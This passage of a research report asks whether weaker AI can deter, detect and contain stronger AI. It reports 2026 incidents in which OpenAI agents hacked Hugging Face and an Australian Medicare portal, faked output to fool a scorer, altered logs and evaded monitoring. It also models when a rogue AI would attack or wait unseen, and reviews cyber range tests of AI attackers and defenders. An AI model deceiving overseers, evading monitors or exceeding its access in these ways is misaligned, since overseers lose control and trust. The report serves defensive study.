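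The same paper uses the formula to contrast nuclear standoffs with a race to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. It assumes that the winner would dominate the loser in every domain, so the loser couldn't strike back. But a loser with nuclear missiles could strike back unless the new AI disarmed it first. Goldstein and Salib make this argument in Lawfare (March 2025), writing that the winner won't rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who study technology and security at the Carnegie Endowment, made a similar argument to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez. They said AI would give only limited dominance as long as rivals could survive a nuclear first strike and retaliate.

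### How AI could undermine a retaliatory force

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things an attacker must achieve at the same time to disarm a nuclear power.

| Requirement | Why it has been hard | How a lead in AI might help |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a launch on warning | The defender can fire before the first warhead lands | Faster missiles; attacks that confuse warning systems |
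| Destroy the submarines | They are hard to find | Radar satellites and underwater drones that track them |
| Destroy the mobile launchers | They move and scatter | The same satellites |
| Destroy the silos | Each needs almost a direct hit | More accurate missiles |
| Stop the surviving missiles | Interceptors cost more than missiles | Cheap interceptors in orbit |
| Overcome the taboo on nuclear use | Fallout would kill millions | Small, accurate warheads that kill far fewer people |

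If each step had a 90% chance and the steps were independent, all six would succeed only about 53% of the time. Pimpale notes that good missile defense makes up for some failures elsewhere, so the real odds could be better. He thinks the obstacles have mostly been financial, and that a leader whose AI does most of the engineering could build what it needs by the mid-2030s.

His argument depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, the amount one side spends to cancel a dollar of the other's spending. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the side with the missiles has the cost advantage. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the advantage shifts to the defender. A lagging state that builds more missiles would then spend ten times as much on each one as its opponent spends to intercept it.

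His evidence doesn't quite support a reduction that large. He looks at the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up about half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the $10 million interceptor would still cost more than $3 million. A bigger cut would also require much cheaper production and parts. Pimpale expects this, partly because some components cost far more than their materials, but this part of his forecast is less certain.

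Generous and colleagues worry more about time. Updating a warhead typically takes a decade. They write that construction of the first U.S. Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the class should serve until late in the century. The 2031 date probably refers to the first patrol, because an earlier U.S. Navy schedule had delivery in fiscal 2028 and a patrol in 2031. The shipyards are already late. GAO, the U.S. government's audit office, reported a Navy estimate of delivery between October 2028 and February 2029, and Breaking Defense reported in April 2026 that the Navy was aiming for 2028.

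A submarine takes about a decade to go from construction to patrol. If AI capability keeps doubling every four months, an attacker's AI improves by a factor of eight each year. The lag that matters for deterrence may therefore be in hardware. Defenders whose AI is only three months behind could still be stuck with a submarine that their rivals have learned to find.

Generous and colleagues suggest keeping many different ways to retaliate, including weapon types that America developed but never deployed, so that one breakthrough wouldn't defeat them all. They admit that this could start an arms race. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is more pessimistic. It argues that nuclear weapons only give a state time to invest in a more resilient force, and that a state without comparable AI won't manage this quickly enough.

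Others think the side hiding its weapons will keep its advantage. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such attacks and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Fearon may well be right about the physics, since a submarine is easier to hide than to find. But deterrence also depends on what leaders believe, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. A state that is falling behind may also automate its launch decisions, a step with a precedent in the Soviet "dead hand" system. Automation makes retaliation more certain but also raises the risk of accidental war.

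Deterrence can fail even when the victim's weapons are safe, because a state can't retaliate if it doesn't know who attacked. Generous and colleagues expect AI to make some cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons very hard to trace. Difficulty tracing attacks could be the most serious weakness in deterring a rogue AI system. A system that hides its part in an epidemic might provoke two governments into retaliating against each other.

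### Sabotaging the leader's project

A trailing state can also try to keep the leader from getting further ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, describes this as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If one country tries to build superintelligence, its rivals derail the project, first with covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort with physical attacks on data centers. Since every country expects this, none should try. Sabotage doesn't require AI comparable to the leader's, only the ability to break what the leader is building. MAIM limits the actual lag instead of raising the tolerable one.

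The plan requires states to see dangerous progress early and to be able to stop it, as *Refining MAIM* points out. That paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. Pimpale adds that sabotage works only if it comes early, because once the lead is large enough, the leader has already trained the AI that gives it that lead. The trailing side therefore has to act when the evidence is weakest.

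Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI deterrence isn't like nuclear deterrence. They also question whether America or China could pull decisively ahead, since the two are probably only months apart. A reply, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, says the most likely route to dominance is AI research that runs without people. A lead of a few months could then grow very large, because a feedback loop widens any gap.

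Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a different problem in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). If leading projects become very hard to hack or sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile attack alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. The better the leader's AI is at protecting its project, the sooner this happens, so a long lag weakens the sabotage meant to prevent it.

### Deterring an AI system

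Deterrence between states relies on leaders who fear losing their cities, their power and their lives. Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, notes in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AI systems may not be deterred from escalation in the way people are. Generous and colleagues go further, doubting that an uncontrolled AI would perceive threats, weigh costs and change its behavior to avoid punishment, as deterrence requires. Sanctions, lawsuits and even force may have little effect once it can copy itself and secure its own computers and energy.

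A rogue system may still have something to lose. If Stuart Russell is right that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, the risk of losing its computers should give it a reason not to attack. In the formula above, D would then be the computers and copies it expects to lose if the attack fails. But D shrinks as the system spreads, and a threat to destroy its computers is hard to believe if hospitals and banks use the same ones.

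The formula also assumes that waiting is safe. In a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't attack keeps what it has. A rogue system may expect people to find it and shut it down, in which case it loses something by waiting. If that loss is W, the smallest prize worth attacking for becomes

V = (I + (1 − π) × D − W) / π

When W, the system's expected loss from waiting, exceeds I + (1 − π) × D, the system gains by attacking however small the prize. Suppose it loses 1 by attacking and another 50 if the attack fails, and the chance of success is 90%. It then gains by attacking if W is more than 6. Governments could lower W by promising to leave the system alone, but few would want to, and the system would have to believe them. In the LessWrong discussion, Thane Ruthenis doubts that the superintelligence would keep its side of a deal either, because people couldn't enforce the deal or check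 compliance.

Defenders have more control over π, the chance that the attack succeeds. Filters, masks, verified software and separate command systems all lower it, whether or not the attacker fears punishment. Buterin's argument about partial failure is strongest here. If π falls from 90% to 10% in the same example, attacking is worthwhile regardless of the prize only if the expected loss from waiting exceeds 46.

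A system can also wait for π to rise, as long as nobody has discovered it. It might spend years becoming more capable and more widely trusted while defenders start using equipment it designed. The threat of failure would then only postpone the attack. Generous and colleagues recommend using that time to monitor for rogue AI and to prepare teams and resources before one gets loose. They also want better secrecy, because developers now train AI on published accounts of how people plan to detect and counter it.

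## Detecting the actions of a stronger system

A rogue system that waits for a better moment to attack has to stay hidden until then. Defenders who find it early can act before it is ready, which could make up for weaknesses in their other defenses. Noticing an intruder may also take less skill than keeping one out.

### One alarm against many steps

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak borrows a saying from a former colleague, Butler Lampson, that an alarm does more than a lock to protect a house from burglars. He writes that much AI safety work is about locks, such as training models to refuse harmful requests. An attacker who wants help with a weapon can keep asking until the model answers once. If the company also looks for suspicious requests, the attacker has to avoid detection every time.

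Suppose each action has the same small chance p of raising an alarm, independent of the others. A system that takes n actions then stays hidden with probability

(1 − p)^n

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If each action had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of raising an alarm, the chance of raising none would be about 1 in 44 million.

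However, a more capable system might need fewer actions and make each one look more ordinary. With a tenth as many actions, each a tenth as likely to raise an alarm, it would stay hidden 84% of the time. As the lag grows, monitors become less reliable and each action is less likely to raise an alarm. The chances of detecting each action also aren't independent. If nobody monitors the computers that the system uses, no action raises an alarm, and a long attack is as likely to stay hidden as a short one.

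Barak adds that companies can flag activity on weak suspicion, because a mistaken flag leads only to an investigation. But a firm that records 10 million actions a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand would have 10,000 false alarms to check, and at ten minutes each, that would take more than 200 people working full time. AI much weaker than the attacker could sort many of these alarms. Barak thinks monitoring may eventually need more computing power than the work it monitors. He also warns that heavy monitoring could make it easier for governments to control their citizens.

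When people misuse a company's model, all their requests pass through the company's computers. A rogue system running on its own computers sends the company no requests, so defenders can see only what it does to other people's systems. Detection then works only if the system's actions leave traces, someone is looking for them, and the response comes in time.

### Breaches disclosed in 2026

In 2026 several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into real systems during testing. These cases show how long people took to notice the break-ins, although the agents were not attempting a takeover.

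The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it affected some internal datasets and several credentials, and the company found no tampering with public models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20, nine days after it began.

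The delay was much longer in Australia. On June 18 an OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics in a portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on September 10, 84 days after the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had logged the breach by August 12, so the company took up to 55 days to notice it and at least another 29 to tell the government. No one saw its email until the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

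The agency that runs the portal apparently never noticed the breach on its own. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone.

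In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also admitted that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organizations in tests going back to April, so at least one breach went undisclosed for three months or more.

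These cases support Barak's argument in one respect, because they show that a single alarm can expose earlier breaches. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing old test records after the Hugging Face attack, and it has now told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents. But the known cases are weak evidence of the average time to detection, because they exclude breaches that nobody has noticed.

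### Whether the traces survive

The agents in the Hugging Face attack left a lot of evidence. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged on an unauthorized message board. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI.

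The agents had tried to tamper with this evidence. OpenAI was testing them on hacking problems, some of them impossible, and many agents had found a way to cheat. They wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and mark them down for cheating. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained faked output, though only in small trials that were easy to spot. The agents also altered some activity logs, but the investigators did not see them change the master copies the transcripts came from.

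This is only a weak test of whether traces would survive a rogue system's efforts to erase them, because the agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer and rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Inside OpenAI's own systems, they also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. If they had used those credentials to switch the tool off, OpenAI might have taken even longer to notice.

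The investigators could read the agents' reasoning only because OpenAI was running the agents. Hugging Face had a record of the attackers' actions, which was enough to reconstruct the attack but not to identify who was behind it. Governments looking for a rogue system on stolen computers would be in the same position as Hugging Face. They could protect their own records by sending a copy of each entry to a machine that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. This doesn't require advanced AI, and it preserves the evidence even if the attacker later takes over every other machine.

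### Alarms that nobody acted on

OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Axios and Forlini, 2026).

| Signal | Response | Time before OpenAI traced the attack to its agents |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees an agent using a message board, and others reaching the internet without permission | The sighting does not reach the leaders who handle the July 5 incident | About eight weeks |
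| June 27: a monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff decide that the test can continue | 23 days |
| July 4: agents overload a shared software service, which fails | The security team repairs it, and testing resumes | 16 days |
| July 16: Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask about its own data | 4 days |
| July 19: an alert flags unusual use of credentials | OpenAI investigates and starts stopping the tests | 1 day |

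The July repair illustrates Barak's point about locks. The security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. But OpenAI didn't understand who was getting past its security, and by July 8 agents were back on the internet and had built another board. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

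OpenAI used AI to monitor models' written reasoning during much of its training and internal coding work, but not during the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because the company had improved its monitoring methods using the behavior it found in this incident. Still, even a much less sensitive monitor would have been better than none.

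Monitors don't always need to understand an attacker's plan to detect an attack. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) recommends specialized AI that learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. Banks already do this to catch fraudulent payments within milliseconds. Hugging Face's monitoring and the July 19 alert at OpenAI both picked up unusual activity in much the same way. The defender starts with an advantage, since a bank has years of records of its customers' payments and an intruder may have none.

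The approach works less well where unusual behavior is expected. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, so staff would have expected some signs of hacking, which may be one reason the June alert didn't alarm them. A patient system could also learn what a bank considers normal and keep its theft within those limits. It would then have to steal slowly, which helps the bank, but spying or recruiting allies might not look unusual.

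### Whether the response comes in time

Detection prevents harm only if

time to notice + time to respond < time the attacker needs

The agents did much of their damage at Hugging Face within 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend slowed its response (July 11 was a Saturday).

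It is also unclear how much Hugging Face's response helped stop the attack. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. But Wijk and colleagues report that activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, and they don't know why those runs ended. A system that kept going might have done more damage before anyone removed it.

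OpenAI paused some training after the incident. It now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The new policy makes false alarms more disruptive, since each one can interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI eventually wants shutdowns to be fully automatic.

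Once defenders know about an attack, they can call on people and institutions that the attacker can't match, but these act at different speeds, and some wouldn't work against a rogue system. OpenAI could stop the agents because it owned the computers they ran on, and it later locked away the main model involved. Hugging Face had no such control. It reported the attack to law enforcement, and Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about six weeks after the attack. A subpoena can force a company to hand over evidence, but it can't do much to a system that has copied itself to computers nobody has found.

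Reporting rules could help outsiders learn of incidents sooner. European law already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Next Web points out that the duty applies only once a model is on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never put on the market.

For some attacks, no realistic response is fast enough. By the time the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach, the agent had held the statistics for 12 weeks, and deleting them would not have made them secret again. Likewise, an alarm after a virus is released can limit the spread but can't undo the release. Detection helps defenders most when an attack needs many visible steps before it does irreversible harm.

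### The weaker AI at Hugging Face

Hugging Face first used language models, which it doesn't name, to sort through its security data. Together, the signals they picked out revealed the intrusion. The company then used AI to work out what the attackers had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with commercial models. They refused much of the work because the log contained real attack commands and their safeguards couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, run on its own computers. The model helped reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took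 hours instead of the usual days.

GLM-5.2 was almost certainly weaker than the attackers. CAISI had judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, and the main attacker was an unreleased model that OpenAI, its developer, called even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody has measured the gap between GLM-5.2 and the main attacker.

A weaker model did useful defensive work against a stronger one, but only by reading a record of what had already happened. Hugging Face doesn't claim that GLM-5.2 raised the first alarm or blocked the agents. The model's main advantages were that it could read thousands of entries quickly and didn't refuse the task. Refusals by other models also meant that the AI Hugging Face could use was further behind the stronger model than the AI it could buy.

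### Missing attention or missing intelligence

Most of the delays in 2026 came from a lack of attention. An OpenAI team saw the warning signs in May, the monitors that could have caught the agents were switched off for those tests, and the company knew about the Medicare breach for weeks before telling the government. Kwon called that breach "not super-sophisticated". Since then, OpenAI has started monitoring its training in real time, and it told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The drop from 84 days to two probably came more from watching for breaches and reporting them promptly than from smarter monitors, although one breach may have been harder to spot than the other.

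Inattention was only part of the problem, because on June 27 staff looked at the alert and misjudged it. To see the danger, they would have had to realize that agents meant to work alone were sharing their discoveries. The sightings in May would have helped them realize this. An AI system that read every team's reports might have made the connection, and it wouldn't have needed to be as capable as the agents it was watching.

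Weaker AI can review very large amounts of data. OpenAI now spends more than $500,000 a day to have its models search around 50 petabytes of old data for similar incidents, more than any human team could read. Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and reported no breaches of Australian government sites. The quality of such reviews is uncertain. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable", and a review that finds nothing may have missed something.

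Intelligence would matter more against a system that deliberately hid from people. The agents at OpenAI put much of their effort into deceiving a scorer and left a long trail of messages that people could read. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If the next system is as careful to deceive its human overseers as these agents were to deceive the scorer, weaker AI that watches it constantly will still catch its mistakes, but the system may make too few for anyone to notice in time.

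## Experiments in which weaker AI defends computer networks

After the break-in at Hugging Face, a weaker model helped by reading a record of what the attackers had done. Researchers have also run experiments in which AI agents defend a network while another AI system attacks it. In a few of these experiments, the defender's model was much weaker than the attacker's. Those few come closest to directly testing how much a lag hurts defenders.

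Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant experiments in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. A cyber range is a network of practice computers on which people rehearse attack and defense, and normally nothing on it responds to attacks. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 break into several ranges, first undefended and then defended by AI agents that could change passwords, block addresses and stop suspicious programs.

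Without defenders, the attacker's success ranged from 41% to 100%. The 41% comes from eight networks on a platform called MHBench, where the attacker captured 67 of 164 "flags" (hidden files that prove an attacker has reached a machine) in 60-minute sessions. The 100% includes two larger networks that the attacker eventually took over.

The defending agents ran either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a small model meant to run on a company's own computers. Alias2-mini was a very weak attacker. It captured no flags on MHBench, and on another practice network it captured 1 of 27 in almost eight hours, while Opus 4.6 captured 14. If defending a network took the same skills as attacking one, alias2-mini should have been a very weak defender too.

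### Standard protections on small networks

The researchers tested defenders on two MHBench networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured.

| Defense | 6 machines | 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

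The choice of defending model made almost no difference. In seven of the eight arrangements, the attacker captured as many flags against alias2-mini as against Opus 4.6, and in the other the results differed by one flag. How much of the network the agents protected mattered far more. When an agent protected a single web server on the smaller network, the attacker used the same flaw to break into an identical server beside it, which a more intelligent agent on the first server wouldn't have prevented.

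The defenders also had large advantages that didn't depend on their model. They had administrators' access, while the attacker had to discover how the network was laid out. The weaknesses were well known, such as an old flaw in web software and unchanged default passwords. An agent could close most of them by working through a standard list. alias2-mini did this in 3 to 5 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took 4 to 15.

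The agents that earned perfect scores on the larger network set every machine's firewall to refuse connections by default, which made the servers unreachable. Their instructions told them to keep services running, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues scored only the flags. By that measure, a defender who disconnected the whole network would also get a perfect score. In practice, a defender has to keep services usable while protecting them, as a bank does with its payment system.

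### Two larger networks

CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for armies and governments, supplied two harder tests. One network modeled a technology company, and the other, from a military intelligence exercise, modeled a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defenders had a 30-minute head start, full documentation and administrators' passwords. Sessions had no fixed time limit.

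| Network | Defender | Machines the attacker took | Length of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
| Military exercise | None | 16, including some outside the original 15 | About 48 h over several sessions |
| Military exercise | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min |
| Military exercise | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min |

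The military network held under both defenders, but for different reasons. Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out within another 16. alias2-mini never detected it. It put firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the network's firewalls, watched the wrong part of the network, and looked for Windows attacks when the attacker was using Linux tools. Under alias2-mini, the network held because it already had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts.

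Those protections probably only delayed the attacker, since the same attacker eventually got past them when nobody was defending. The fair comparison for alias2-mini's run is an undefended session of about the same length, in which the attacker took 3 of the 15 machines. The attacker took none against alias2-mini, which is a small improvement at best and may be luck.

On the company network, alias2-mini detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 needed about two hours. (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call this ten times faster, but their figures give a factor of six.) It also removed malicious software that an earlier intruder had left behind, which Opus 4.6 missed. But none of the 66 agents it ran in parallel changed the passwords that the attacker was using. The attacker stole the login data for every account on the network 1 hour and 44 minutes into the exercise, so the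 early detection had given alias2-mini roughly an hour to respond. In the fourth hour, when the attacker already controlled the network, one of the agents locked alias2-mini out of its own machine by turning off password logins before setting up a replacement.

Opus 4.6 changed all the main passwords, so the attacker had to find the new ones. But it left the default passwords on the network's security monitoring software. That software had recorded the commands that set the new passwords, so the attacker logged in and read the new passwords there. The defender lost the network even though it had no lag, but it made the attack take nearly three times as long.

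The defenders succeeded where a standard list of protections covered the likely attacks or where somebody had already secured the network. alias2-mini failed where it had to work out which of many actions would stop a particular attacker, and Opus 4.6 did this better but still not well.

### How far to trust the comparison

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report in summary that defending agents cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%. The 55% comes from the company network, where the attacker took over 6 machines with Opus 4.6 defending, compared with 11 with no defender. The range leaves out the test on the same network in which alias2-mini defended and lost 11 machines, as well as the tests in which an agent guarded a single machine.

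Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report one result for each of 20 combinations of network, defender and arrangement. The attacker's performance varied a lot, so a single result can mislead. In an earlier undefended session on the company network, the attacker took only 6 of 13 machines because some workstations crashed. It took the same number against Opus 4.6. The extra eight hours are better evidence than the machine count that the defender helped. The researchers agree that such tests need repeated runs.

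They also have a stake in the outcome. Most of them work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, and three work for CYBER RANGES, but the paper declares no competing interests. They attribute alias2-mini's failure mainly to instructions that they wrote for Opus 4.6 and never adapted. That may be right, since small models often need more explicit instructions, but they didn't test it. *Certifying Ghosts*, a later paper by the lead author (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), cites the work as a case of a model on a company's own computers containing a leading attacker, but doesn't mention the failure on the company network.

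The attacker was also easier to handle than a rogue system would be. The researchers told it to be stealthy, but it scanned and guessed passwords so noisily that they think their results overstate how well the defenders detect attacks. When a defender blocked it, it began attacking the defender's machine and the system hosting the exercise, until the researchers ruled both out of bounds. In one run it found the defender's instructions on a computer the two shared, took the administrators' passwords from them and bypassed the defenses, so the researchers moved the attacker and defender onto separate machines. A rogue system would not accept such rules, so the defenders' AI would have to protect itself as well as the network.

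### Contests between equal models

Another experiment measures how well AI defends when it does not lag behind the attacker's AI. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 contests of 15 minutes each. Two teams received identical machines with security flaws, and each team had one agent to attack the opponent's machine and another to protect its own. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.

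This gives 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defense:

| Result | Share of 46 attempts |
|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a flaw and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Defender did both, and the attacker never got in | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers when fixing any flaw counted as success. But the advantage disappeared when defenders also had to keep services running, because agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw. The unreachable servers on MHBench are a sign of the same weakness.

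Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between attackers and defenders under the stricter criteria, but 46 attempts are too few to show that the sides are equal. For the test that requires working services, the data are consistent with anything from a 14-point advantage for defenders to a 22-point advantage for attackers. The strictest criterion also makes defense look worse than it was, because it counts a machine as undefended if the agent fixed nothing, even when nobody broke in. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines (about 72%), for reasons that include their own mistakes and the short time limit.

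Each defender had full control of its machine from the start, while the attacker had only its address. If that advantage produces rough equality between identical models, it leaves little margin for a defender with a worse model. Balassone and colleagues didn't test this, because they never paired a weaker defender with a stronger attacker. Some of them work for Alias Robotics.

### Finding flaws before the attacker does

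The best way to defend a program is to find and fix its flaws before an attack. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organizations, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. These included a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. If only the leading model could find such flaws, a rogue system with that ability could find more of them than defenders could.

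In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested whether small, cheap models could find the same flaws. He gave eight of them the faulty FreeBSD function and told them where its data came from. All eight found the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a few characters of text). On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, only one of the eight worked out the whole problem, and another classified the code as secure.

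Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a similar test that gave the models less help. Semgrep ran three leading models and two that it classes as open, eight times each. The table compares the results for the FreeBSD flaw.

| What the model received | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file | Semgrep | GPT-5.4 explained part of the flaw in 2 of 8 runs; the other four models never did |
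| The faulty function alone | Semgrep | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of it in all 8 runs, and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 6 |
| The function, with an account of where its data comes from | Fort | All eight small models found it |
| The function after the repair | Fort | Six models wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs |

The hints affected the results more than the choice of model did. In Semgrep's tests, leading models mostly failed when given the whole file, while one open model did nearly as well as Opus 4.6 when given only the isolated function. *Certifying Ghosts* cites a 2024 study as an example of the same effect. In that study, a GPT-4 agent could exploit 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their published descriptions, but only 7% without them.

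Fort's test shows that small models can recognize a flaw in code they are given, but not that they can find one in a large program. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point. Fort acknowledges this limit but argues that defenders can make up for it with a system that selects the code to examine. He also argues that many cheap models searching everywhere will beat one excellent model that has to guess where to look. His company, AISLE, sells such a system. Semgrep, which sells code scanning, also reports better results when ordinary software first picks out the suspicious places.

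Checking a program one function at a time would replace a search with many small checks, which weaker AI does better. But, as with monitoring, so many checks produce a lot of false alarms. If ten of a program's 10,000 functions are faulty, a model that finds all ten but wrongly flags one sound function in ten also produces about 1,000 false reports. Fort's models wrongly flagged the repaired function much more often than one time in ten, though that is a hard case because the code still resembles the faulty version, and his prompt may have encouraged them to report something. Only one model was right in every run on both the faulty and repaired versions. Checking functions separately would also miss flaws that arise from how they interact.

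Turning a flaw into a working attack is harder than recognizing it. Mythos fit a long attack into a small space by splitting it across 15 messages, a method none of Fort's models came up with. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that two attempts to replicate Anthropic's findings left open whether Mythos is still better at building working attacks. Defenders can usually fix a flaw without attacking it. But Semgrep notes that a working attack is the way to prove that a reported flaw is real, so users of a model that can't build one have more reports to check by hand.

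In 2026, defenders who could buy closed models lagged only briefly at finding vulnerabilities. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites an AISI evaluation that found the two models comparable. When the post appeared, about five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, GPT-5.5 was already on general sale.

### Giving a weaker model fewer decisions

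*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) measured how much a stronger model helps defending drones when the attackers' model stays the same. It simulated four defenders that had 40 seconds to keep intruders out of an area. The intruders always ran a cheap model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The defenders ran either the same model or OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, and divided up the work through an automatic auction.

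When the defenders' model could rewrite the bidding rules, four intruders broke through in 23 of 30 games against the weaker model and in 7 of 30 against the stronger one. But when the weaker model could choose only among options the researchers had written in advance, it did as well as the stronger model did when free to rewrite the rules. Most of the stronger model's advantage in this setting came from not misusing that freedom.

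The stronger model was also harder to fool with false reports. When one drone gave all the orders and another sent false positions, intruders broke through in 4 of 60 games against the stronger model and 22 of 60 against the cheap one. Other deceptions worked on both models. When the researchers showed the defenders pictures of intruders disguised as birds, the stronger model ignored the intruders in about 60% of its decisions. A one-sentence warning cut that to between 0 and 25%, but the cheap model still dismissed or neglected roughly half of the intruders.

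These results come from a simple game, not a computer network, and Ullah and colleagues never tested a weak defender against a stronger intruder. They also paused the game whenever a model was deciding, which hid one advantage of smaller models, their speed. The cheap model typically took 2 seconds per decision and the stronger one 5.7, so in a real 40-second attack the stronger model would have had time for only about seven decisions in a row.

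Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, applied a similar restriction to network defense. Their agents could read a limited set of records and request an action from an approved list, and ordinary software rejected any request that didn't fit. In 18 trials against an automated attack on a small network, the agents contained the attack 13 times. In four others the software rejected a badly formatted report, and in one the agent decided not to act. The approved list limits the damage an agent can do if it makes a mistake or is tricked, but it also rules out any response not on the list. Barbieri and colleagues didn't measure how often the agents would block legitimate traffic.

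### Which tasks tolerate a lag

The table gives a rough judgment for each kind of work. Most of these judgments rest on a handful of runs.

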